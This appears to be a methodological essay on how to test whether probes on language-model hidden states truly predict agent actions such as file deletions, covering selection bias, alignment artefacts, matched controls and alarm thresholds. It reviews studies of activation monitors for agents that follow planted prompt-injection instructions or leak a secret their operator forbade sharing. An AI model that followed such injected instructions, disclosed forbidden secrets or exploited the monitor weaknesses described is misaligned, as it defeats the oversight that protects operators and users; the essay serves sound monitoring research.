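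Circular analysis can also make a real signal look more specific than it is. In simulations, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to condition D. They located the region by selecting voxels that were more active in A than in D, then compared A with B in the same data. The region appeared to respond more to A than to B in 20 of 100 simulations, when a valid test would give about 5. Similarly, a feature selected because it is more active before deletions than in idle moments could seem to respond more to deletions than to harmless file edits, even if it responds equally to both.

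Of 134 brain-scanning papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one circular analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think all of these papers' main claims were wrong, since some claims did not depend on the affected result and the distortion may often have been small.

With language models, the number of candidates can make the distortion large. Suppose an engineer searches 10,000 independent sparse autoencoder features, none of them related to deletions, and computes a z-score for each (the difference between deletion runs and other runs, divided by its standard error). DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculate that the largest of 10,000 independent standard normal values is 3.85 on average, so the search would typically produce a score around that high by chance. For a single feature chosen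 in advance, chance would produce a score that high only about once in 17,000 tests.

The winning feature looks more predictive when there are fewer incidents. If its values follow a bell curve, a z-score of 3.85 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61 with 100 deletion runs, but about 0.81 with ten. On new runs the expected AUC is 0.5 in both cases. A search is therefore most likely to produce a convincing false precursor for rare and serious incidents, where researchers have few examples. Real features are often correlated, which reduces the number of independent chances of a false positive, but trying several layers and distances before the outcome increases it. Choosing among a few dozen layers inflates the AUC much less, and could hardly explain the AUC of 0.988 or more that Cox and colleagues found on anachronisms.

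A plausible description of the winning feature provides little protection against selection bias. *SAE-Audit* (2026) trained probes to predict the results of clinical trials and asked a language model to name each feature that the probes selected. A feature passed the test if a second model could use its name to identify the passages where the feature was active. In one prediction task, 46% of the features from a trained autoencoder passed, as did 20% of those from a random, untrained dictionary. A harder version of the test reduced these shares to 25% and 4%, which distinguished the two much better, but some random features still passed.

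*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights. Some directions in its hidden states correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests removes such weak correlations but not the probe's success, since even a random network passes on some information about its input words. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and checking whether the trained one does better.

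The most direct remedy for circular analysis is to choose the signal on one set of runs and test it on another. The researcher must fix the feature, the layer, the distance before the outcome and the alarm threshold before looking at the test runs. A feature chosen by luck will then do no better than chance on average. If there are too few incidents to split, the researcher can rotate which runs are held out, but must repeat the entire search without them each time. The researcher can also choose the signal from unrelated data, as Sofroniew and colleagues did when they built emotion vectors from stories. But picking the most striking of their 171 vectors after reading a transcript would reintroduce a milder form of the circularity.

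The two sets should also come from different prompts. If ten runs of one prompt are split between them, a probe can do well on the test runs by recognising the prompt.

Even a careful split protects only against chance patterns. A feature that detects disk-space requests will score well on new runs too, as long as those requests remain the main source of deletions. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) found features that predicted when a model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, but many were entangled with the topic, the format of the question or the arrangement of the answers. The researchers filtered out the most affected features and steered the model with the rest. This shifted the model's preferences more than steering with control features did, but it rarely changed the answer, and the direction of the effect often depended on the wording of the prompt and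 the order of the options.

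## What aligning runs to a chosen moment does to the apparent timing

A researcher can keep every run, test the signal on fresh ones, and still misjudge how early it appears. Saying that a signal came 20 tokens early requires a moment to count back from, and the researcher can usually find that moment only in a finished run. If the output is a delete command, for example, an engineer finds the moment by searching each transcript for the command. Counting back from it can produce a lead time even if no process leading to the command had begun when the signal appeared.

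### Slow signals before a chosen peak

A probe's score often changes slowly, since neighbouring tokens share almost all of their prefix. Suppose the score follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fluctuates in the same way from the start of a run to the end. Let r be the correlation between neighbouring scores, and suppose that earlier scores affect the next one only through the current one. Scores k tokens apart then have a correlation of rᵏ. If the engineer picks out tokens where the score equals a, the average score k tokens before them is

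E[xₜ₋ₖ | xₜ = a] = rᵏ × a

The table gives this average as a share of the peak.

| Correlation between neighbours (r) | 5 tokens before | 10 tokens before | 20 tokens before | 50 tokens before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

With r = 0.95, 36% of the peak is present 20 tokens early, although nothing in the process prepares for it.

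Collecting more runs makes the apparent lead longer, even when the underlying process is the same, because the average becomes more precise. Suppose r is 0.95 and the peak is 3 standard deviations high. With 100 runs, the average rises more than two standard errors above zero about 53 tokens before the peak. With 10,000 runs, it does so about 98 tokens before the peak.

The early rise is slightly predictive. Twenty tokens before the peak, the average score is about 1.08. When the score is 1.08 in a live run, the chance of a score of at least 3 exactly 20 tokens later is about 1 in 390, compared with 1 in 740 at a random token. The risk is nearly doubled, but almost all alarms triggered by a score of 1.08 would be false.

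The same build-up appears before a delete command whether a high score makes the command more likely or something else, such as the topic, raises both the score and the chance of the command. It does not appear if the command itself raises the score, because a hidden state does not depend on later tokens. But if the engineer smooths the scores by replacing each one with the average of the 21 scores centred on it, a jump at the command begins to show ten tokens earlier.

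### The word about to be written

Studies of reasoning often count back from the place where the model states its answer. When Han and colleagues did this, their probe's accuracy climbed steeply before the model named the answer and fell just as quickly afterward. It dropped from 85.7% one token before the answer's first mention in the conclusion to 38.9% two tokens after it, about the same as four tokens before it. One would expect a settled decision to stay readable after the model had stated it, so the quick fall suggests that the probe was reading the word about to appear.

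To separate the two possibilities, the researchers used synthetic puzzles called DecisionDepth. Each puzzle introduces several candidates, each once and in the same role, so nothing in the wording marks the right one. The researchers trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer. They trained both on hidden states from just before the first wrong candidate appeared, using only cases where the model had not yet named the right one. Each probe compares the hidden state with a vector for every candidate and picks the best match.

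The two probes have different chance levels. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next candidate is always a wrong one at these positions, so a probe that has learned only to avoid the right answer would score 1/(K − 1). Han and colleagues therefore subtract each probe's own chance level before comparing them:

gap = (accuracy for next mention − 1/(K − 1)) − (accuracy for final answer − 1/K)

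Because K varies between puzzles, they average the chance levels.

| Model and task | Positions | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 51.1 |

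The last row uses a public benchmark and is weaker evidence. Only 61 positions came before the first mention of the right answer, so the researchers instead used a larger set that includes later positions.

The pattern also held before the final layer of Qwen3.5-4B, so the final layer's role in preparing the next token might explain only part of why the next mention is so easy to read. At layer 20 of 32, the probes scored 90.6% for the next mention and 21.2% for the final answer. At layer 16, neither was readable.

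A low score for the final answer could also mean that the probe was too weak to find it. The researchers tested this by adding the right candidate's vector to the hidden states at three strengths and retraining the probe each time. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 97.5% at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth, and 24.9% at about a thirtieth. With nothing added, it was 22.1%, so if the model represents its answer along this direction at all, the signal is very faint. The model might represent the answer along another direction, which this test would miss. On the logical-deduction task, the probe couldn't detect even the signal added at a tenth of full strength, so its failure to find the answer there is weaker evidence that the answer is absent.

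Han and colleagues analysed only correct runs. This matters little for Qwen3.5-4B, which solved nearly all the DecisionDepth puzzles, but Llama-3.1-8B solved only 51.1%, so the analysis leaves out about half of its runs, in which it settled on a wrong candidate. If the model sometimes goes wrong by committing too early, early commitment would be easiest to find in those runs. The researchers also kept only positions where a wrong candidate came next. This may hide some leanings toward the right answer, because a model that already favours it may be more likely to name it next.

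In an exploratory experiment, researchers replaced the hidden state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the second candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the run. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. The large effect on the next name is unsurprising, because a state just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write it. The tiny effect on the answer suggests that the model's next mention can change without changing its conclusion, although the researchers had not decided beforehand how small a change would count as none.

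### When the final answer is easier to read

The same researchers found the opposite pattern with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. This time the model produced a long chain of thought, and the probe pooled the hidden states of the whole prefix, as Boppana and colleagues' probe did. They used every position where an option letter appeared within the next 64 tokens and the first such letter differed from the model's final answer. Over 467 questions, the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 23.0 points at layer 22, while the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 points.

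The probe for the final answer was 40.2 points above its baseline even before any option letter had appeared, so the next word cannot explain this result. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's own answer.

Still, the size of the difference is hard to interpret, because the final answer stays the same throughout a run while the next letter keeps changing. A probe that gave one fixed letter per question could in principle always be right about the final answer, but even with the best choice of letter it would be right about the next letter at most 57.7% of the time. The final answer may therefore be easier to predict for a probe that pools the whole prefix.

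Han and colleagues can't say what reversed the order, because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed together. They tried to test both models on both tasks, but on DecisionDepth the new probes for the next mention did not train properly, which they treat as a probe failure rather than evidence that the information was missing. In an exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B also showed the stronger final-answer signal on MMLU at layer 19, although it had shown the reverse on DecisionDepth, so a difference between the two models is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

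Any study that measures back from an answer can add a probe for the next mention with little extra work. If the final answer is readable when the next mention isn't, or long before any candidate appears, the researcher can set aside the simplest alternative explanation, that the probe is only detecting the next mention. Even then, the answer may be readable at a point where the model could still change it.

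### Dating commitment backwards

Some studies align runs to a moment of commitment instead of the first mention of the answer. They check which answer the model favours at many points in a finished run, find the last change, and treat the answer as settled from then on. Zhang and colleagues define commitment this way, with an added margin, and call it retrospective. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues' EEG study uses a similar measure, the last time that a curve left its baseline.

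This definition can give an early date even when nothing has been decided. Suppose two players toss a fair coin 1,000 times. One gains a point for heads, the other for tails, and whoever has more points at the end wins. In half of all games, the winner takes the lead for good within the first 500 tosses, even though the coin is fair until the last toss.

If we ignore exact ties at halfway and at the end, the halfway leader loses when the second 500 tosses favour the other player by more than the existing lead. Those tosses favour the other player half the time, and in half of those cases the margin exceeds the lead, because the two halves of the game are alike. The halfway leader therefore loses a quarter of games. In each of those games the scores must draw level after halfway, and from a level score either player is equally likely to win. So games that draw level after halfway are twice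 as common as games the halfway leader loses, and they make up half of all games. In the other half, the halfway leader stays ahead to the end.

For a long game, the chance that the last change of lead comes within the first fraction x is

P(last change before x) = (2/π) × arcsin √x

This is the *arcsine law*. The last change of lead has a 50% chance of falling in the first half of the game, and about a 20% chance of falling in each of the first and last tenths. It is least likely to fall in the middle. So in about one game in five, a researcher working backwards from the result would conclude that the winner had "committed" with at least 90% of the game still to play. But someone watching the game would give the leader only about a 60% chance of winning after 100 tosses.

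*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) used a backward definition of this kind. In the study, gpt-oss-20b moved through a small text grid, reasoning before each move, and had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers made it choose a direction immediately at 98,310 points in the reasoning behind 1,276 moves. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which its preferred direction never changed. The median commitment point was 0.49 of the way through the reasoning, almost exactly what the coin game would give.

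The number of changes is also similar to that of a fair random walk. The model's preference changed 6.0 times on average before commitment, while a walk checked 77 times, the average number of checks per move here, would change sides about five times. The chance that the model's preference changed between one check and the next fell by a factor of seven, from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last. The walk's rate of change would fall by a factor of about four, because its distance from a tie tends to grow. The model's larger drop is some evidence of more settling than the walk would produce. The model also had four directions to choose from. The leading option is easier to overtake when there are three others instead of one, so an undecided contest would tend to settle later than the coin game does.

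A median near the midpoint cannot by itself distinguish a decision from random drift, because a model that settled on a move halfway through would give the same median as the walk. The similarities therefore do not show that the model's preference changed at random. Its steps also need not be equal in size or free of any trend, as the walk's are. A median of 0.49 means that halfway through the reasoning, the preference would still change at least once for about half of the moves.

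Okcu and colleagues have other evidence that preferences sharpened. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 over the final quarter. That average relies on hindsight, but a measure of how concentrated the preferences were, which doesn't require knowing the eventual move, rose from 0.34 to 0.91. The pattern was nearly the same at points before the model had first named a direction as its choice, so the rise is not just the model repeating an earlier statement. A more direct test would measure how often a preference of, for example, 90% at the midpoint survives to the end. If it survives about nine times in ten, a monitor can rely on it without knowing when the last change will come.

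In the 753 moves where a stated choice could be located in the text, the forced preference stabilised before that statement in 99.87% of cases, with a median lead of 523 tokens. A high percentage is to be expected, because once the text has announced a move, a model forced to choose will nearly always repeat it, so the last change in preference almost has to come earlier. The length of the lead is more informative, but it is also measured backward from the stated choice.

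The definition can also give a late result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) asks for a direct answer at successive points in a written solution. It defines commitment as the first point after which every direct answer is correct, and finds that this point is usually near the end. A model could often answer correctly from the prompt alone, but then gave wrong direct answers at later points.

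Backward dating can also make commitment look too late. Suppose a model favours the right answer throughout, but each check has an independent 10% chance of giving a wrong one. On average, only nine correct checks will follow the last wrong one, however long the run is. In a run of 1,000 checks, commitment would seem to come in the last 1%. Since slow drift tends to produce early dates and independent errors tend to produce late ones, a researcher needs to know how the preference fluctuates before interpreting the date of its last change.

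*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses the largest jump in the model's confidence in its answer, which the researcher again needs the whole run to find. On average, this jump comes nearer the midpoint of the reasoning than the end. That is weak evidence of an abrupt change, because the average would also be the midpoint if the largest jump were equally likely to fall at any step. The jump's size is better evidence, and it suggests that the 3,119 runs of gpt-oss-20b probably do contain an abrupt change. Their largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second-largest, whereas the two largest of 50 random steps drawn from a bell curve would usually be close in size.

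### Measuring at fractions of the way to the answer

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) measures hidden states at fractions of the distance to the answer rather than at fixed token intervals. The study asks Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Of 210 runs, 194 recommended walking, 10 recommended driving and 6 did neither.

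Jo then examined 16 of the walking runs and 6 of the driving runs with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Jo asked the oracle whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive" at the start of the reply, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way to the recommendation, just before it, and over a span beginning with it.

| Place in the run | "Walk" readings in 16 walking runs |
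|---|---|
| Start of the reply | 6 |
| 25% of the distance | 8 |
| 50% of the distance | 9 |
| 75% of the distance | 12 |
| Just before the recommendation | 10 |
| From the recommendation onwards | 11 |

The counts seem to rise as the recommendation approaches, but the increase from the start of the reply to just before the recommendation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Jo accepts that the counts don't show whether a commitment grew stronger or was there all along.

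Even a clear rise would not give a lead time. The 75% mark is 10 tokens before the recommendation in a run that takes 40 tokens to reach it, and 500 tokens before in a run that takes 2,000. Jo's sample mixes runs with and without extended reasoning, so each row of the table combines very different distances. If the oracle's reading always switched to "walk" 15 tokens before the recommendation, the switch would fall at 62.5% of the distance in the 40-token run and above 99% in the 2,000-token run, and the average over many runs of such different lengths would look gradual. A monitor could not use these marks either, because nobody knows where 75% is until the model has made its recommendation.

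To place the marks, Jo also needed runs in which a simple text-matching program could find the recommendation. Jo had rejected this program for scoring the runs because it missed too many recommendations. It found none in four of the ten driving runs, so those were dropped, and the remaining runs probably state their recommendations more plainly than usual. An earlier version of the experiment shows how much missing endpoints can matter. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, runs with extended reasoning appeared to recommend walking less often, but 31 of them had reached the limit before recommending anything. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the difference disappeared.

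The title's claim of commitment fits poorly with the driving runs. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 walking runs and in 5 of the 6 driving runs. For unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it. If that is right, a "walk" reading means that the question suggests walking, and the model can still recommend driving a token later. The oracle is also unreliable. Even with the recommendation in view, it answered "walk" in only 11 of 16 walking runs, and in 2 of 16 when Jo asked an open question about what the model would answer.

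Jo checked whether the oracle was just repeating words from the text it examined. In eight cases the examined span contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", and the oracle answered "walk" in five. Wording further away did seem to matter, since the oracle answered "walk" in 12 of the 13 cases where only "walk" appeared within 25 tokens of the span.

### Early signals in the text itself

Neuroscientists have run into a similar problem with speech. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022) reports that a listener's brain activity contains information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before the word begins. The researchers aligned electrode recordings of people listening to a story to the start of each word, and found that a vector representing the word could predict the recordings from before the listener heard it. Many took this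 as direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, reproduced the effect with magnetic recordings from three people who each heard about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They also reproduced a second sign of prediction, a stronger early effect for words that are easier to predict from context.

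Then they replaced the brain recordings with things that cannot predict anything. One test used fixed vectors for the words being spoken at each moment, and another used the sound of the speech. Both signs of prediction appeared again. The sound of "Sherlock" does not predict "Holmes", but the two words often occur together, so a statistical model given the vector for "Holmes" can learn what the sound was like half a second earlier. It can learn the brain's response to "Sherlock" in the same way. Antonello (2026) calls this the "mirage" explanation in the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*

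The dependence is hard to remove. The original researchers discarded repeated pairs of words, but the effect survived this in the speech sounds too. Schönmann and colleagues also subtracted from each word's vector whatever the previous word's vector could predict. The vectors then no longer predicted one another, but they still predicted the earlier sounds. As long as a vector identifies its word, the statistical model can relearn which sounds usually come before that word.

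They do not rule out that the brain makes predictions, for which there is other evidence. They suggest using the stimulus as a benchmark and counting a brain signal as a sign of prediction only if it is stronger than the one in the stimulus. Their own magnetic recordings did not pass this test, but such recordings are noisy, and electrodes on the brain might do better. The same problem affects classifiers that identify the upcoming word from brain activity, and more powerful classifiers may make it worse by finding subtler dependencies.

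Text written by a language model also has such dependencies. In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 42.6% instead of the expected 33% or so, because models tend to discuss multiple-choice options in order. Similarly, a coding agent about to delete a file may first write that the disk is full or that it will clear old caches. A probe on the hidden states at those words could predict the deletion 30 tokens ahead by recognising the words. The engineer can check for this by training the same probe on fixed word vectors for the text so far, which contain no computation by the agent.

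The comparison with speech is imperfect because the agent wrote the text that the probe is given, whereas the listeners did not write the stories they heard. If the agent had planned the deletion, the plan might have shaped its earlier words, and the word vectors would then reflect it. A tie between the two probes would therefore not show whether the agent had a plan. The engineer could still conclude that reading the hidden states gave no earlier warning than reading the transcript.

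## Which comparisons show that a signal is specific to the outcome

A rising probe score is evidence of a coming deletion only if the score rises less at moments when the agent could have deleted a file and didn't. A run without a deletion has no obvious moment to use for this comparison. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with healthy people, who have no date of falling ill. Their solution applies to language models with little change.

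### Controls that are still at risk

Suppose an agent issues its delete command at token 400. The engineer takes other runs on the same prompt that reached token 400 without deleting anything, marks token 400 in each as a *pseudo-event*, and compares the scores leading up to the deletion with the scores leading up to the pseudo-events. The runs that reach a given token without the outcome form the *risk set* at that token, and *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* calls choosing controls from it *risk-set sampling*. *Lactic acidosis incidence with metformin in patients with type 2 diabetes*, a study of a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, assigns each control the date on which the matched patient entered hospital.

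Only data from before the outcome should count in the comparison. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis*, which concerns a bowel disease in premature babies, explains that a diagnosis changes how staff feed a baby, so feeding after the diagnosis is no evidence of what caused the disease. Likewise, scores recorded after a model issues a delete command can't serve as a warning of it.

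A control may have the outcome later. *Effect of adverse events on non-adherence and study non-completion in malaria chemoprevention* selects controls without regard to what happened to them afterwards, so one woman could be a control first and a case later. Similarly, a run that deletes a file at token 600 can be a control at token 400, because nobody watching at that point could have known to exclude it. Excluding such runs makes the signal look more predictive than it is, just as discarding ambiguous controls does. Keeping them also means that the odds ratio from the sample estimates the *hazard ratio*, which is how many times more likely the outcome is in the next moment when the signal is high than when it is low.

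An earlier window of the same run is a much poorer control, as it was for Jeay-Bizot and colleagues' EEG classifier. A score that only counted tokens would perfectly separate the earlier window from the later one, but its AUC would be 0.5 against pseudo-events at token 400.

Even with pseudo-events, the probe may detect only that some command is coming, because at token 400 one agent may be starting a command while another is halfway through reading a log. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, a study of agents that read instructions planted by an attacker, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in one analysis by comparing only episodes in which the agent was about to call the same tool. The engineer could likewise place pseudo-events just before harmless file commands. If the engineer also matches the last sentence before the command, the comparison may remove what made the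 deletion likely, so it is safer to report results with and without that last match.

The choice of controls also determines what a probe learns. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) ran an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B through simulated office tasks. The agent followed planted instructions with an unsafe tool call in 141 cases, resisted them in 99, and faced no attack in another 40. Sinha first trained a probe to separate the 141 cases from all the others, but it mostly learned to detect attacks. It separated resisted attacks from clean cases perfectly (AUC 1.000), but before the action it ranked followed attacks above resisted ones with an AUC of only 0.672.

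A probe trained only on attacked cases reached an AUC of 0.853. Part of this gain comes from a better classifier, because the first probe compared each hidden state with the class averages and the second used logistic regression. When both probes used class averages, the AUC rose from 0.672 to 0.763, which still supports Sinha's point.

### Comparing runs of one prompt

A researcher can extend the matching on prompts to a whole evaluation. If κ is the share of the AUC's pairs in which both runs come from the same prompt, Jia and colleagues' formula is

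AUC over all pairs = κ × AUC within prompts + (1 − κ) × AUC between prompts

In the earlier example of two programming tasks, 18 of the 100 pairs compared runs of the same task. The predictor that used only the task had an AUC of 0.5 on those pairs and 81/82, or 0.988, on the others, so its overall AUC was 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.900. As the number of prompts grows, κ, the share of pairs that compare runs of the same prompt, shrinks. If deletions are spread evenly over 500 prompts, κ is only about 1 in 500, and the overall AUC is almost no guide to how well the probe does on same-prompt pairs.

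Jia and colleagues restarted their agent several times from the moment it read the planted instructions. They gave other models the first 30% of its reasoning and asked how likely the agent was to comply. On the banking tasks, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.58 over all pairs of runs and 0.52 over pairs with the same starting point. Replacing each of its scores with the average for that starting point raised the AUC to 0.64. GPT-4o's scores reflected how risky the situation was, and the differences between its scores for runs with the same starting point were mostly noise. A DeepSeek model that reasoned before answering had an AUC of 0.76 over all pairs and 0.74 over pairs with the same starting point, so its scores did distinguish between runs.

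Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, applied the same test to hidden states. The model, Ouro-RLTT, passes each token through the same layers four times. Kirin sampled four answers to each of 1,164 logic questions and used the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion. Over all answers, a probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.683. A baseline that combined the model's confidence in its tokens with simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, reached 0.681. Those facts can't distinguish between two answers to the same question, and on such pairs the baseline picked the correct answer 52% of the time. The probe picked it 74% of the time, but with only 73 pairs, the 95% interval is 64% to 83%.

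Even this result has another explanation, because fixing the prompt removes differences in difficulty but not in how soon the model states its answer. In most pairs, the model stated the wrong answer sooner than the right one. In a later check on a larger set, the probe was right in 76% of such pairs and 52% of the rest. It may have been detecting how soon the model would answer more than whether the answer would be wrong.

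### Predicting from the question alone

A probe at the last token of a prompt cannot distinguish between runs of that prompt, but it can still be useful. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the hidden state at the end of each question in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Like Cox and colleagues, they used the difference between two average hidden states as the probe, one for trivia questions that a model went on to answer correctly and one for the rest.

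On held-out trivia questions, a probe on the hidden state predicted the models' success with AUCs of 0.734 to 0.826. For five of the six models, a classifier given only an OpenAI embedding of the question's text did better. When the researchers tested both methods, without retraining, on questions about which country a city is in, the probe did better, with AUCs of 0.732 to 0.880 against 0.663 to 0.710 for the text classifier. Neither method worked well on grade-school maths problems, where the probe's AUC was between 0.499 and 0.601.

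Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains a signal of the model's own competence that does not come from the meaning of the question. The probe's success on new subjects is good evidence that it did not just memorise quirks of the trivia questions. But each model answered each question once, with no random sampling, so the results do not show whether the probe detects that an answer will be right or that the question's subject is well known. This difference may not matter for passing hard questions to a stronger model.

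Testing on unseen prompts matters for smaller changes too. The score of Sinha's probe fell from 0.853 to 0.795 when the training and test data shared no user tasks. The score of a simple classifier of the visible text fell further, from 0.793 to 0.673.

### Scoring forward from fixed checkpoints

Matched controls show whether a signal was higher before deletions than at comparable moments, but not how an alarm would perform, because the engineer chose the moments after seeing where the deletions were. In *forward scoring*, the engineer fixes checkpoints in advance, such as every 50 tokens or just before every command. At each checkpoint, the probe scores the prefix of every run that has not yet deleted anything, and the engineer records whether a deletion follows within the next k tokens.

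The checkpoints must not depend on the run's final length. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, agents that complied with the attacker reasoned for longer. Among runs with the same starting point, final length alone distinguished those that complied from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.63. A prefix that ends 30% of the way through the reasoning carries some information about the final length, which is not available to a live monitor.

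Three results of forward scoring matter to an operator. The first is precision on runs that nobody has selected or rebalanced. The second is the number of false alarms per run, since a long run has many chances for one. The third is warning time, the number of tokens or seconds between the first alarm and the command.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, offers a more flexible version. Let T be the checkpoint interval in which the deletion happens. The *hazard* is the chance of a deletion in interval t, given that none has happened before it:

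λₜ = P(T = t | T ≥ t, prefix)

Efron used logistic regression to estimate hazards in 1988, as *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) recounts. Each run contributes one row of data per interval, labelled 0 until the interval with the event, which has the label 1 and is the last. With a hidden state hₜ as the input, the model is

log(λₜ / (1 − λₜ)) = αₜ + w · hₜ

Each interval has its own constant αₜ, so the constants, not the weights w, account for deletions being more common late in a run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits this kind of model to agents that decide at each step whether to claim something or defer, using the experimental conditions instead of hidden states.

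The chance of a deletion somewhere in the next k intervals is

1 − (1 − λₜ₊₁)(1 − λₜ₊₂) … (1 − λₜ₊ₖ)

If the hazard is 0.1% in each of twenty intervals, the probability that the outcome occurs in one of them is 2.0%. The engineer has to forecast all twenty hazards from the current prefix, because the later hidden states do not exist yet. *From Detection To Anticipation* (2026) does this for stuttering, using a single model to forecast the hazard in each of the next fifteen 0.1-second intervals.

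That paper also shows how to treat recordings that stop too soon. A run that hits its token limit is *censored*, meaning that nobody knows whether a deletion would have followed. A fixed window of k tokens would wrongly count it as harmless, whereas a hazard model uses the intervals before the cut and drops the rest. A run that finishes its task is not censored, because no deletion can follow. Ignoring censoring can cause large errors. In Kirin's maths data, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct, so many of the earlier "errors" were unfinished answers.

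### Forward tests of activation monitors

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a monitor of this kind on agents that hold a secret. An operator tells the agent never to share a value, such as a password-like token for deploying software, and a second agent asks for it over up to 20 rounds. The agent often refuses several times and then gives in. Before each call (a reply or tool command), a probe reads the hidden state at the last input token. Raghav trained the probe on five scenarios and tested it on the sixth, and compared each call that leaked the secret only with calls from the same scenario and round, a form of risk-set matching.

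| What the probe had to predict | AUC, Qwen3-32B | AUC, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the episode ever leaks | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| A leak in this round or the next | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| A leak in the next call | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| A leak in this call | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The probe's warning is strong but comes very late. Raghav tested it on separate episodes with Qwen3-32B, using a threshold that 5% of calls exceeded when nobody was asking for the secret. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent kept refusing. Of all flagged calls, 24% were leaks. Leaks were unusually common in this setting, occurring in 38 of 89 pressured episodes, so that share would be far lower in ordinary use.

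If every flag had halted the agent, the alarm would have stopped 59% of the episodes without a leak, because a typical one contains 23 calls, any of which could raise a false alarm. A stricter threshold halted only about 5% of these episodes, but it caught just 10 of the 38 leaks. Raghav chose that threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off, so even this result may be slightly optimistic. A threshold set on the training episodes halted 29% of the episodes without a leak.

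Raghav also checked whether the signal was specific to breaking the rule, using new episodes in which the agent was sometimes allowed to share the value. When the agent had just read the value, at least 97% of both permitted and forbidden disclosures set off the alarm. At other times, 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones did. The probe therefore mostly detects that a disclosure is coming. The permitted disclosures also involved no pressure, so the remaining difference could reflect the pressure rather than the rule. In the file example, the equivalent comparison is with deletions that the user asked for.

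Gao (2026) reports a less encouraging result in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. An agent read planted instructions, and a probe predicted whether it would carry them out. Gao gave the agent ten attempts at each case and counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt set off the alarm. The probe's AUC over single attempts was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt.

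The two figures are compatible because the AUC gives every pair equal weight, while the threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. To be 95% confident of staying within the limit, Gao had to set the threshold at the second-highest score among 100 harmless cases. Counting ten attempts together also makes the limit harder to meet, because if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless cases will have at least one. Gao presents this as a stress test, and it had 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the plan required. Among other probes, the two main monitors that used hidden states gave false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of the test cases at a threshold meant for 10%, which suggests that the test cases differed from those used to set the threshold.

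Setting a strict threshold takes many harmless runs. If an engineer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless runs, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. In a second experiment Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, so no threshold qualified, and the false-alarm rate was zero only because the monitor never raised an alarm.

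### What the hidden state adds to the text

Gao points out that a hidden state depends only on the prefix, so an ideal reader of the text would predict the outcome at least as well as any probe. Because real readers are not ideal, a probe may still extract the information more easily or with less compute. To find out, the engineer trains a text classifier on the same prefixes and labels, with the same split between training and test prompts.

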